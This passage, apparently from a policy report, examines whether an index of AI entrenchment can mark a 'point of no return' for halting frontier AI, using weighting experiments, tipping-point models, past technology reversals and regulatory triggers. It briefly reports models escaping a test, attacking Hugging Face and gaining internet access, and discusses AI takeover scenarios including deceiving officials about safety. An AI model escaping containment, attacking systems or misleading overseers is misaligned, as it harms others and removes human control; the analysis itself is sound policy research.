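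The version with fixed end points uses the upper limits given earlier: $500 billion for capex, $100 billion for revenue and 100% for use. The three inputs score 22.8, 1.4 and 43.8 out of 100 in 2025, for a mean of 22.7, and 42.0, 17.0 and 55.9 in 2026, for a mean of 38.3. The logarithmic version keeps those upper limits and adds lower limits of $5 billion for capex and $0.1 billion for revenue. Capex then rises from 67.9 to 81.2 and revenue from 38.2 to 74.3, while use stays on a linear scale. The version relative to GDP assumes that GDP grew by 5% over the year, before adjusting for inflation.

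| Scale | Rule and weights | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the two dates | Any of the three means or maxima | 0 | 1 | Fixed in advance |
| 2025 = 100 | Maximum | 100 | 1,211 | +1,111% |
| 2025 = 100 | Arithmetic, equal | 100 | 508 | +408% |
| Relative to GDP, 2025 = 100 | Arithmetic, equal | 100 | 486 | +386% |
| 2025 = 100 | Arithmetic, 60% capex, 20% each for the others | 100 | 378 | +278% |
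| 2025 = 100 | Geometric, equal | 100 | 305 | +205% |
| 2025 = 100 | Geometric, 60% capex, 20% each for the others | 100 | 249 | +149% |
| 2026 = 100 | Arithmetic, equal | 47 | 100 | +113% |
| Fixed end points | Arithmetic, equal | 22.7 | 38.3 | +69% |
| Logarithmic | Arithmetic, equal | 50.0 | 70.5 | +41% |
| Fixed end points | Maximum | 43.8 | 55.9 | +28% |

An entrenchment index built from the same three inputs can therefore rise by 28% or by more than 1,000%. Changing only the base year from 2025 to 2026 cuts the arithmetic mean's growth from 408% to 113%. With 2026 set to 100, Anthropic's revenue starts at 8, so its twelvefold growth adds 92 points instead of more than 1,100.

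The geometric mean grows by 205% whichever base year the designer picks, because its growth depends only on the growth factors and the weights. Units and upper limits cancel out as long as each scale starts at zero. This is an advantage for tracking a trend, but a weak obstacle still offsets a strong one. The designer has to choose between a rule that gives stable growth rates and one that fits how a halt might fail.

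Taking the maximum works badly here because the result depends entirely on the limits set for each input. With fixed limits, business use is the largest input in both years, although it matters least for a halt. It ranks first only because percentages have a natural limit of 100, while the limits for capex and revenue are invented and high.

Equal weights don't give the inputs equal influence. With 2025 as the base, Anthropic's revenue accounts for 91% of the rise in the arithmetic mean. The share is 59% on the logarithmic scale and 33% with fixed end points. The rise in the first version therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's sales, though a reader could take it for a broad measure of AI's economic role.

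The index rose in every version, but this is a weak result because all three inputs rose, so any positive weights would produce an increase. When the inputs diverge, the direction can depend on the weights. Suppose that next year capex falls by 30%, revenue doubles and business use stays the same. The geometric mean rises by 12% with equal weights, but falls by 19% with 80% of the weight on capex and 10% on each of the others. The choice of weights would then determine whether the index showed that a halt had become easier, at a time when a government would most want to know.

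### Uncertainty analysis

An uncertainty analysis repeats the calculation many times with different reasonable choices and reports the spread of results. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the choices that cause most of the spread. For the geometric mean with 2025 as the base, the general formula is

E = 100 × 1.84^w₁ × 12.11^w₂ × 1.276^w₃

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. If every such set of weights is equally likely, 90% of the results lie between 156 and 764. The equal-weight value of 305 is near the middle, but a reader who saw only that number would have no idea how wide the range is.

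How sensitive an index appears to its weights depends largely on the range of weights the analyst tries. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores industries on their potential to change through AI, tested 10,000 sets of weights within 0.05 of its own. Five industries moved by an average of 0.19 places in the ranking, and the paper concluded that the data rather than the weights determine their order. The same test gives a seemingly reassuring range of 273 to 342 for the prototype, but it assumes that the original weights are nearly right, which a critic would dispute.

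The index also depends on the choice of data. If a designer mistakenly joined the Census Bureau's old and new questions, business use would appear to grow from 10% to 24.6%, and the geometric mean would be 380 instead of 305. If the revenue input covered more companies and grew fivefold rather than twelvefold, the index would be 227. A published index should report such alternatives alongside its main value. It should also distinguish the spread caused by uncertain data from the spread caused by the designer's choices, because better data will reduce only the first.

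### Varying the weights of the Tortoise index

The Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise Media is a good real-world test because outsiders have recalculated it. The 2023 edition ranked 62 countries by AI capacity, using a weighted sum of seven scores. Research had the largest weight (0.26), followed by commercial ventures (0.24), and government strategy had the smallest (0.04). Tortoise acknowledged that the weights were subjective and based them partly on how complete the data were.

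In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) kept Tortoise's data but replaced its weights with random sets of weights. For each set, they recalculated every country's score and recorded which country in each pair scored higher. They then ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the sets.

The United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places. The United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th, while South Korea rose from 6th to 4th and Germany from 8th to 5th. Across the whole list, about 30% of pairs of countries, or roughly 570 of 1,891, changed order between the old and new rankings.

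Completely random weights are a harsh test because they can give government strategy ten times the weight of research, which few people would consider plausible. Campello and colleagues also tried random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance. With these, the United Kingdom stayed 4th, but South Korea fell to 9th. Moving just 0.01 of the weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places.

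They also found that several of the seven scores overlap. Research correlated at about 0.85 with both development and commercial ventures, so the index partly counted the same strength three times, and research had the largest weight. To correct for this, they used the Choquet integral, a variant of the weighted sum that discounts overlapping scores. With Tortoise's own weights, one version of this correction changed the top ten only by swapping Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany.

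Campello and colleagues conclude that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they are closer, on average, to the rankings that random weights produce. This is partly because they built their rankings from the same random draws. Their more useful result is that the highest and lowest positions stay much the same under almost any weights, while positions in the middle often change. Something similar would apply to years in an entrenchment index, which has no countries to rank. A year in which every indicator was much higher than before would stand out under any weights, but the order of two similar years would depend on the weights the designer chose.

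### The case against "mashup" indices

Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls a composite a mashup index when existing theory and practice give little or no guidance on how to design it. Its builder can make an unusual number of design choices more or less at will. Ravallion accepts that a single number is appealing, but argues that users need clearer warnings about what it means and how sensitive it is to the data and weights. Even with those warnings, he doubts that such indices add much beyond monitoring the components separately.

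The prototype's scale, weights, base year, upper limits and rule for combining the indicators were all free choices. Different choices gave results from 28% to 1,111%, and no theory of entrenchment ruled out any of them.

The OECD defends composite indices by arguing that the lack of an objective way to set weights doesn't invalidate an index if the whole process is transparent, and that composites should start discussions rather than settle them. The statistical audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* found that the choice of weights, structure and averaging rule had an important effect on the rankings of a few countries, mostly in the middle, but held that this should not count as a weakness. The audit also defended the arithmetic mean as a way to put countries at an early stage in context. Defenders also argue that indices can change behaviour. The World Bank's *Can an index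 ever be a good measure of social inclusion?* is critical of indices, but concedes that the Human Development Index spurred governments to improve health care and schooling.

Transparency lets a reader see that the designer chose a base year, but it doesn't make one base year more correct than another. The defence based on behaviour also applies poorly to an entrenchment index. A government can improve its human development score by building schools, which are useful even if the weights are wrong, but it gains nothing from an entrenchment index if it misjudges whether it can still halt AI development.

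Ravallion's remedy is for theory to catch up with measurement, which is feasible for part of entrenchment. GDP can combine millions of different goods without a panel of experts because it uses prices as weights. A designer can likewise add up the losses from a halt that have a dollar value, without normalising them or choosing weights. This would still require assumptions about how fast chips lose value and how much of each asset's earnings depends on newer models, but unlike a weight of one third, those assumptions could be tested against evidence. Military reliance and political resistance have no price, so they would have to stay outside the total.

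## Whether a point of no return can be read from an index

Adding up the dollar losses from a halt could show that halting AI is getting more expensive. Many readers would also look for an index value, such as 500, beyond which nobody can stop frontier AI. Whether such a value could exist depends partly on what "point of no return" means, and writers on AI use the phrase in at least four ways.

### Four meanings

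**Physical irreversibility** means that nobody can undo what has happened. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and thousands of people download them, no government can recall every copy. People could still halt the training of new models, because that takes a data centre that somebody can switch off. A halt would be physically impossible only if AI systems could stop people from switching off data centres, or if anyone could train a frontier model on hardware that nobody can find.

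People who call AI too big to stop usually mean that governments could still stop it, but none would accept the consequences. Of the meanings of "point of no return", this is the closest to what an entrenchment index measures. It also fits the term least well, because a government can change its mind or be voted out.

**Loss of the ability to enforce a halt** means that a government can't make developers obey an order to halt. Suppose training today's best model takes 10,000 GPUs, and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds every year. Matching that model would take 123 GPUs after four years and 14 after six, and 14 is too few to count as a monitored cluster under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. No one could tell from company accounts when the number had fallen that low.

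**Loss of influence** is what Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, means by the point of no return. His October 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI holds political power. In one example, a developer has a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, and rivals will soon build their own. In another, weaker AI earns so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the last, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that nobody listens to warnings about the risks. Only the second example would clearly show up in data on investment and revenue.

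These points could arrive in any order, and some definitions combine them. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) places the point of no return where humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. The AI might be able to do it at once, or AI might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate against it. A halt might become unaffordable long before that, and then affordable again after a market crash.

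For an entrenchment index, the relevant state is one in which nobody who wants a halt can get one, because no government will pay for it or none can enforce it. The claim that some index value marks this state rests on four premises:

1. There is a threshold at which a halt stops being achievable.
2. The threshold lies in the quantities that the index measures.
3. People can find out where it is before they reach it.
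4. It stays in the same place.

### Whether there is a threshold

Majority voting is one reason to expect a threshold. When all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, a bill needs 218 votes to pass. If each year of investment turns a few more members against a halt, support for it will fall below 218 in some particular year.

Tipping-point theory gives another reason. It describes systems that resist pressure for a long time and then change abruptly. A simple equation with two stable states is:

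dx/dt = x − x³ + a

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast that state changes, and a is the pressure on the system, such as the amount of money invested. Negative values of x represent a country where a halt is politically possible, and positive values represent one where the AI industry can block a halt. When a = 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, and it returns to its resting state after a small disturbance.

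As the pressure a increases, the lower resting state rises. At a = 2 / (3√3) ≈ 0.385 that state disappears, and the system moves to the upper state, near x = 1.15. It returns to the lower state only when a falls below −0.385, a property called hysteresis. Even in this model the change is reversible, but reversing it takes a much larger reduction in pressure than preventing it would have.

The jump depends on the first term, +x, which makes the system reinforce its own movements. AI may have feedback of this kind, because investors who expect no halt lend more, which gives more people a reason to oppose one. But the November votes against data centres suggest that growth also creates opponents, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. If the second were stronger, the first term would be −x, and the equation would have only one resting state for each value of a, so the state would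 change smoothly as the pressure rose, with no threshold.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay made a deeper objection, that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular means of intervening. Suppose a 1 kg ball is dropped, and a net can catch it only while its momentum is below 19.6 kg·m/s. The last chance to catch it comes after 2 seconds (19.6 / 9.8). With a net two and a half times as strong, it comes after 5 seconds. Similarly, Congress acting alone, a treaty with China and an emergency order after a disaster would each have its own last date on which it could work.

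Kokotajlo agreed, and noted that the essay had defined the point of no return relative to a "we" with some influence to lose. The reader still doubted that anyone could identify one in practice, because people lose influence gradually through many events, including the founding of OpenAI. Kokotajlo answered that the definition starts from the influence people have now, so past losses don't count.

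A threshold is therefore plausible for one named government using one named tool. A single threshold for "stopping AI" is much less plausible.

### Whether it lies in what the index measures

The best argument for this premise is that people who would lose money from a halt have a reason to fight it, and filings show roughly how much they would lose. Kokotajlo's own example of an industry too profitable to slow down works this way.

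The best-known argument against reading a point of no return from an index is also by Kokotajlo. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) criticizes the use of world economic growth to date the arrival of transformative AI. Faster growth and an AI-induced point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, but different capabilities might cause them, after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that similar capabilities cause both, after similar delays.

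Kokotajlo lists several ways in which the point of no return could come before AI speeds up the whole economy. Speeding up the economy requires designing products, building factories and making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining power over a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A dangerous AI might not need to take over anything, at least at first, if officials could be persuaded that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it added little to measured growth.

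Kokotajlo argues that economic growth and the point of no return are only loosely connected, using European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo says the arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

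Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose forecasts the essay criticises, still expected growth to accelerate first, according to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay. One reason was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies can use them before much better versions exist. Christiano also objected to the historical example. A reader of the EA Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that growth in individual countries is a better measure than world growth, and that change was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries' GDP is a better measure but thought most of the argument still held.

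Recent figures support Kokotajlo's argument about GDP, since Furman estimates that the enormous spending on data centres has barely raised it. But they also show why the argument is weaker against an entrenchment index, because contracts and capital spending rise well before economic output does, and computing capacity helps make AI more capable.

An index would still miss capabilities that a company keeps to itself, because a model that isn't on sale has no customers or revenue to measure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

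Politicians' reasons for refusing a halt are a more immediate problem. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump giving a similar reason, that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead. Neither mentioned lenders or half-built data centres. A government that refuses a halt for this reason might also refuse one at half the present level of investment, and might agree to one at twice the present level if China stopped too.

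Such an agreement depends on diplomacy, which financial data don't record. Alexander gives a 15% chance that, if Washington decided it wanted a pause and approached China now, the talks would produce a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

The best reason to hope that a threshold can be known in advance is that some systems behave differently as they approach one. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence from lakes, the climate, financial markets and epileptic seizures. Near a tipping point, such a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Their effects accumulate, so measurements vary more and each one is more strongly correlated with the one before.

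In the equation above, the recovery rate near the lower resting state is k = 3x² − 1. If random shocks of constant size hit the system, the variance is proportional to 1 / k, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e^(−k).

| Pressure a | Lower resting state x | Recovery rate k | Variance, relative to a = 0 | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
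| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

These signs are appealing because they let an observer see the threshold approaching without knowing where it is, but they aren't reliable warnings. A large enough shock can push a system past the threshold before the signs appear, and some abrupt changes don't involve a tipping point.

AI data series are too short to show a rise in correlation reliably. The standard error of a correlation r estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − r²) / n). Quarterly capex since early 2023 gives 14 changes, or seven in each half of the record. If the true correlation rose from 0.14 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, the difference of 0.28 would have a standard error of about 0.51 and could not be distinguished from chance. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each half would need about 92 readings, or 46 years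 of quarterly data in total.

The record also has to be stationary, meaning that its average and spread would stay constant if the system itself were not changing. AI spending is not stationary. Suppose capex always fluctuates by 5% around its trend. When the trend rises from $114 billion a quarter to $210 billion, the typical fluctuation rises from $5.7 billion to $10.5 billion and the variance increases 3.4-fold, although the system's stability has not changed. A designer could subtract the trend first, but with so few readings the result would depend largely on the choice of trend.

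Capex may be the wrong series to use. The signs are meant to detect when a system is about to leave its present state. If a halt is possible now, the useful series would measure how quickly politics recovers after pressure from the industry. Monthly polls on a halt might provide such a series after several decades.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Climate science shows how hard it is to date a tipping point even with much better data. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Many models suggest it has two stable states, and a collapse would severely cool northern Europe.

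Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, adjusted for global warming. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, fitted an equation for a system near a tipping point, and assumed that the pressure on the circulation had grown at a steady rate since the 1920s. Their central estimate for the collapse was 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded with medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100.

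Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) raised three problems in their reply, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. The simple equation and the steady growth in pressure might not hold in future. The temperature of one patch of ocean might not represent the whole circulation. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so changes in coverage, and in how researchers fill the gaps, can themselves alter the variance. When they tried other reasonable data and assumptions, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

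A simplified calculation shows how a small error in the estimated recovery rate can widen the range by decades or centuries. Near this kind of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls in proportion to the rise in pressure. Suppose the rate was 1.0 in 1924 and is estimated at 0.7 in 2020. Its square has fallen from 1 to 0.49 in 96 years, and at that pace it will reach zero in 2112. The date would be 2074 if the true rate in 2020 were 0.6, and 2429 if it were 0.9.

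Ben-Yami and colleagues doubt that a collapse of the circulation can be dated, but they don't dispute the danger of one. Researchers studying the circulation had about 1,800 monthly readings and a good physical theory of why two states might exist, while an entrenchment index would have about 15 quarterly readings and no comparable theory.

### No halt to calibrate against

Without warning signs, a designer could still locate a threshold from past attempts to halt frontier AI, but no government has made one. The record is therefore consistent with any threshold, including one the index passed years ago. If governments had tried three times, succeeding at index values of 100 and 150 and failing at 300, the threshold would lie between 150 and 300, provided it existed and stayed constant. Even a few attempts might not be enough to locate it, because governments would choose to act when they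 were unusually frightened or expected little resistance.

OpenAI's own pauses are the closest thing to a test. On 18 August 2026 the company said it would pause some training, weeks after disclosing that its models had escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It announced another pause in late September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, says that a model had briefly gained limited internet access on 2 September and that training resumed on 1 October. The second pause lasted about a week if it began when OpenAI announced it, and at most about four weeks.

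The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly at the present level of investment. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the quarter that included them, although the company also released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, that quarter. But OpenAI chose to pause, could restart when it wanted, and had little reason to fear that investors would abandon it over a few weeks. The pauses therefore don't show whether a developer could withstand an enforced halt with no end date.

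With no past cases to study, forecasters rely on judgement, and their ranges are wide. Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than 3 years after AGI, a 50% chance that it comes less than 10 years after, and a 75% chance that it comes less than 50 years after. The date of AGI is also uncertain, and Alexander gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045.

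Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project apparently thinks there is still time. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls the plan plausible enough to aim for.

### What past reversals can supply

Governments have ended or restricted other established technologies, and those cases offer real costs and durations.

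| Reversal | Duration | Cost | Resemblance to an AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's nuclear exit | 12 years from the final decision in 2011 to the last closure in 2023 | About €2.4 billion in compensation to power companies, plus much larger costs to society | Mostly a withdrawal |
| Phase-out of CFCs | 9 years from the 1987 treaty to the end of most production in rich countries, 23 years worldwide | Lower than early estimates | A withdrawal, with substitutes |
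| End of US nuclear test explosions | Began in 1992 as a temporary moratorium | Billions of dollars a year for simulation and other research | Existing weapons stayed in service |

Germany's exit from nuclear power is the most useful of these cases for testing whether a measured quantity can mark a point of no return. Nuclear power supplied about 22% of German electricity in 2010. That October, parliament voted to extend the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and in June the same parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. An index of nuclear entrenchment based on reactors, investment and electricity would have had almost the same value at both votes.

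The cost of Germany's nuclear exit is still uncertain. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year in a 2019 working paper and €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. Most of it came from air pollution deaths, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. If the cost of a reversal is this uncertain after it has happened, an estimate for a future AI halt should have a wide range.

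Other countries' experience makes a general threshold look even less likely. Sweden decided in 1980 to close its reactors by 2010 but abandoned the plan when they still supplied about 40% of its electricity. Lithuania closed its only nuclear plant in 2009, when it supplied more than 70% of the country's electricity, because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership. A threshold between 22% and 40% would fit Germany and Sweden but not Lithuania, where the plant's share of electricity affected the cost of closure but outside pressure decided the outcome.

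CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50% cut in the main ones. *Polluted Data* (Goodstein and Hodges, 1997) reports that in 1988, halving CFC production was expected to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the target had become a complete phase-out on a faster schedule, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. Companies had found substitutes more cheaply than expected, so an index based on the early estimates would have overstated the difficulty of phasing out CFCs.

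That lesson applies only partly to AI, because existing models are a limited substitute for better ones that nobody has built. CFCs are also easier to police, because their emissions can be detected in the air, where a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The end of American nuclear tests is closer in form to an AI halt. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests, stopped in 1992 and kept its arsenal. Its laboratories then relied more on computer simulation, much as AI developers might put more effort into algorithms if they couldn't train larger models. But weapons laboratories depended on government budgets, whereas AI developers depend on investors who want growth, so the case is weak evidence of how large a financial loss a government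 would tolerate.

These reversals are evidence that governments can close large industries, and that doing so may take a decade or more, but they don't establish an index value at which a halt fails. A list of successful reversals also makes success look more likely than it is, because failed attempts are easier to forget.

### Whether the threshold stays put

Some factors that determine a threshold change slowly. The number of votes needed to pass a law rarely changes, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A designer might reasonably treat such factors as fixed over a year or two.

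Tolerance for the cost of a halt can change much faster, as it did in Germany. In the earlier invented example, where a halt costs $600 billion and Congress would accept $1 trillion, a cost that grows by 50% a year passes the limit after about 1.3 years. If an accident doubles the limit, the cost passes it after about 3 years. A "warning shot" is an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID-19, and Alexander puts the chance of one before the point of no return at 50%. Job losses could have a similar effect, as Dickens hopes.

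The threshold could also fall. A reader of Dickens's essay asked how a stock-market flotation would affect the difficulty of a pause. If millions of people come to own Anthropic's shares through their pensions, Congress may tolerate less loss than it would if the loss fell on a few large investors. The flotation could therefore make a halt harder to pass without changing the index.

A crossing might not be permanent either. If a crash cut the cost of a halt from $1.2 trillion to $300 billion, a government that had rejected a halt as unaffordable could reconsider.

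### A rising cost without a line

Of the four premises, only the claim that a threshold exists is plausible, and only for a particular government using a particular tool. The other three fail on present evidence, because the outcome depends on diplomacy and fear as well as money, nobody has a case to calibrate against, and tolerance can change within months. The weaker claim that a halt gets costlier or less likely to succeed as the index rises could still hold.

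If a sharp threshold exists but its position is unknown, the chance of having passed it still rises gradually as the index rises. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 200 and 1,000. The chance of having passed it is then 25% at an index value of 400 and 50% at 600, rising by one percentage point for every eight points on the index. However, this range is invented, and the index provides no basis for choosing a better one.

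A claim about cost needs fewer assumptions than a claim about a point of no return, and a government could act on it without knowing where that point is. Suppose waiting another year would raise the cost of a halt by $300 billion, and the government sees a 20% chance that it will want one by then. The expected extra cost is 0.2 × $300 billion = $60 billion, so it would be worth paying up to that amount for measures that prevented the increase, such as requiring new computing contracts to lapse without penalty if a law stops frontier training.

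## Thresholds set by convention, and what publishing them does

A government that wants to limit the rising cost of a halt still has to decide when to start. It can start at an agreed index value, even if nothing in the world changes at that value. Similarly, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour lets drivers know what the police will enforce, even though a car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 31. A trigger is an index value that people agree in advance will prompt a stated action. Its designer has to explain the choice of approximate value, but doesn't have to find a tipping point.

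### The Basel score for important banks

Since the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators have made the world's most important banks hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* identify these banks with a score based on 13 indicators. The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. Each indicator measures a bank's share of the total for a sample that includes the 75 largest banks:

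indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount / the sample's total

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Regulators average the indicators in each category and then average the five categories.

An earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives the example of an invented bank. The bank scores 250 for size, 208.3 for links, 391.7 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. It scores about 837 for being hard to replace, but the rules cap that category at 500. Its overall score is (250 + 208.3 + 391.7 + 62.5 + 500) / 5 = 282.5, which rounds up to 283. Without the cap, the score would be 350, which would put the bank in the next bucket and require it to hold more capital.

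| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The bank counts come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese report on the list published on 25 November. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, with the riskier ones counted more heavily.

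A bank that scores 130 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 129, but the cut-off falls between them. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) attributes the cut-off to "policy judgment" informed by several empirical studies. The Committee used data from the end of 2012 to set the bucket boundaries so that the top bucket would start empty, to deter the largest banks from growing further, and that bucket was still empty in 2026.

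This is probably the best model for an entrenchment trigger. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do rather than how likely the failure is, much as entrenchment measures the loss from a halt. The Committee also set a workable cut-off without claiming to know the score at which a failure becomes catastrophic.

Scoring by shares would not suit an AI entrenchment index, because it has the same weakness as scaling between countries. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. The Committee planned to keep the sample totals fixed for three years, which would have given banks an absolute measure to aim at. It dropped the plan because exchange rates would have distorted the scores, and because the scores could have jumped each time the totals were updated.

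### The credit-to-GDP gap

Banking crises often follow years of unusually fast borrowing. Regulators can therefore make banks build up a further buffer of capital in good times and let them use it in bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) bases the guide for this buffer on one number:

gap = credit / GDP × 100 − long-term trend of that ratio

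Credit here includes all private borrowing by households and non-financial companies. The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method of drawing a smooth line through a series. A setting called lambda controls how smooth the line is. Economists usually set it at 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle, but the Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer.

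The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if it is 10 or more. In between, according to the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*, the formula is

buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

If credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

The Committee chose 2 and 10 because they worked reasonably well for past banking crises. It notes that the best values depend partly on lambda and on the length of the data, so someone who changed the filter would have to choose new thresholds.

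The credit gap performed best of the indicators the Committee considered. Property and share prices also rose above trend before crises, but they fell back too early. Still, the Committee warns that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". One problem is that the ratio of credit to GDP rises when GDP falls. If GDP in the example falls by 3% and the trend hardly moves, credit rises to 156 / 0.97 = 160.8% of GDP. The gap is then 10.8 points, and the suggested buffer doubles to 2.5% in a recession, even though borrowing has not increased. The Bundesbank deals with this by keeping the previous quarter's value whenever real GDP is lower than a year earlier.

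The Committee expects regulators to use their own judgement and explain their decisions. European regulators have relied heavily on that judgement. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, find that the authorities follow neither the Committee's guide nor the variables recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the gap but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness. A guide that regulators can ignore is weaker than a rule, but it gives legislators and banks a basis for asking why a regulator departed from it.

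### The Sahm rule

Economists often date the start of a recession only months later. The economist Claudia Sahm wanted a faster signal that would trigger automatic payments to households. In her *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, the payments begin when the unemployment rate has risen by at least 0.50 percentage points. The usual calculation subtracts the lowest three-month average rate of the previous 12 months from the latest three-month average.

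The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule signalled all nine US recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. The rule triggered too early twice, in 1959 and 1969, and gave one false alarm, in 1976.

It went off again in July 2024. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above the low of 3.60%. No recession was declared. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reports that Sahm did not think one had begun. Employment was still growing, and about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force rather than losing jobs. The economics blog Econbrowser recalculated the rise with more decimal places and got 0.49, just under the trigger.

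The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory links an increase of half a point to a recession. The rule describes a pattern in a small number of past cases, and an entrenchment index would have no past cases.

Sahm's rule is meant to trigger payments to households, so the cost of a false alarm can be estimated. The first payment would be 0.7% of GDP, or about $200 billion in 2024. If Congress had adopted the plan, that year's false alarm would have sent the money out in a growing economy, which would have been expensive and perhaps inflationary, but hardly disastrous. The same false alarm would do far more harm if it triggered a drastic action.

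### Two clocks set by judgement

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to represent how close humanity was to destroying itself. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there. Experts have since set it as far from midnight as 17 minutes, in 1991, and as close as 85 seconds, in January 2026. They did not move it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the *Bulletin* could respond.

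IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight represents artificial general intelligence beyond human control. IMD tracks AI's capabilities, autonomy and links to physical systems, along with the state of regulation. Its experts then decide where to put the hand, and by September 2025 they had moved it to 20 minutes to midnight.

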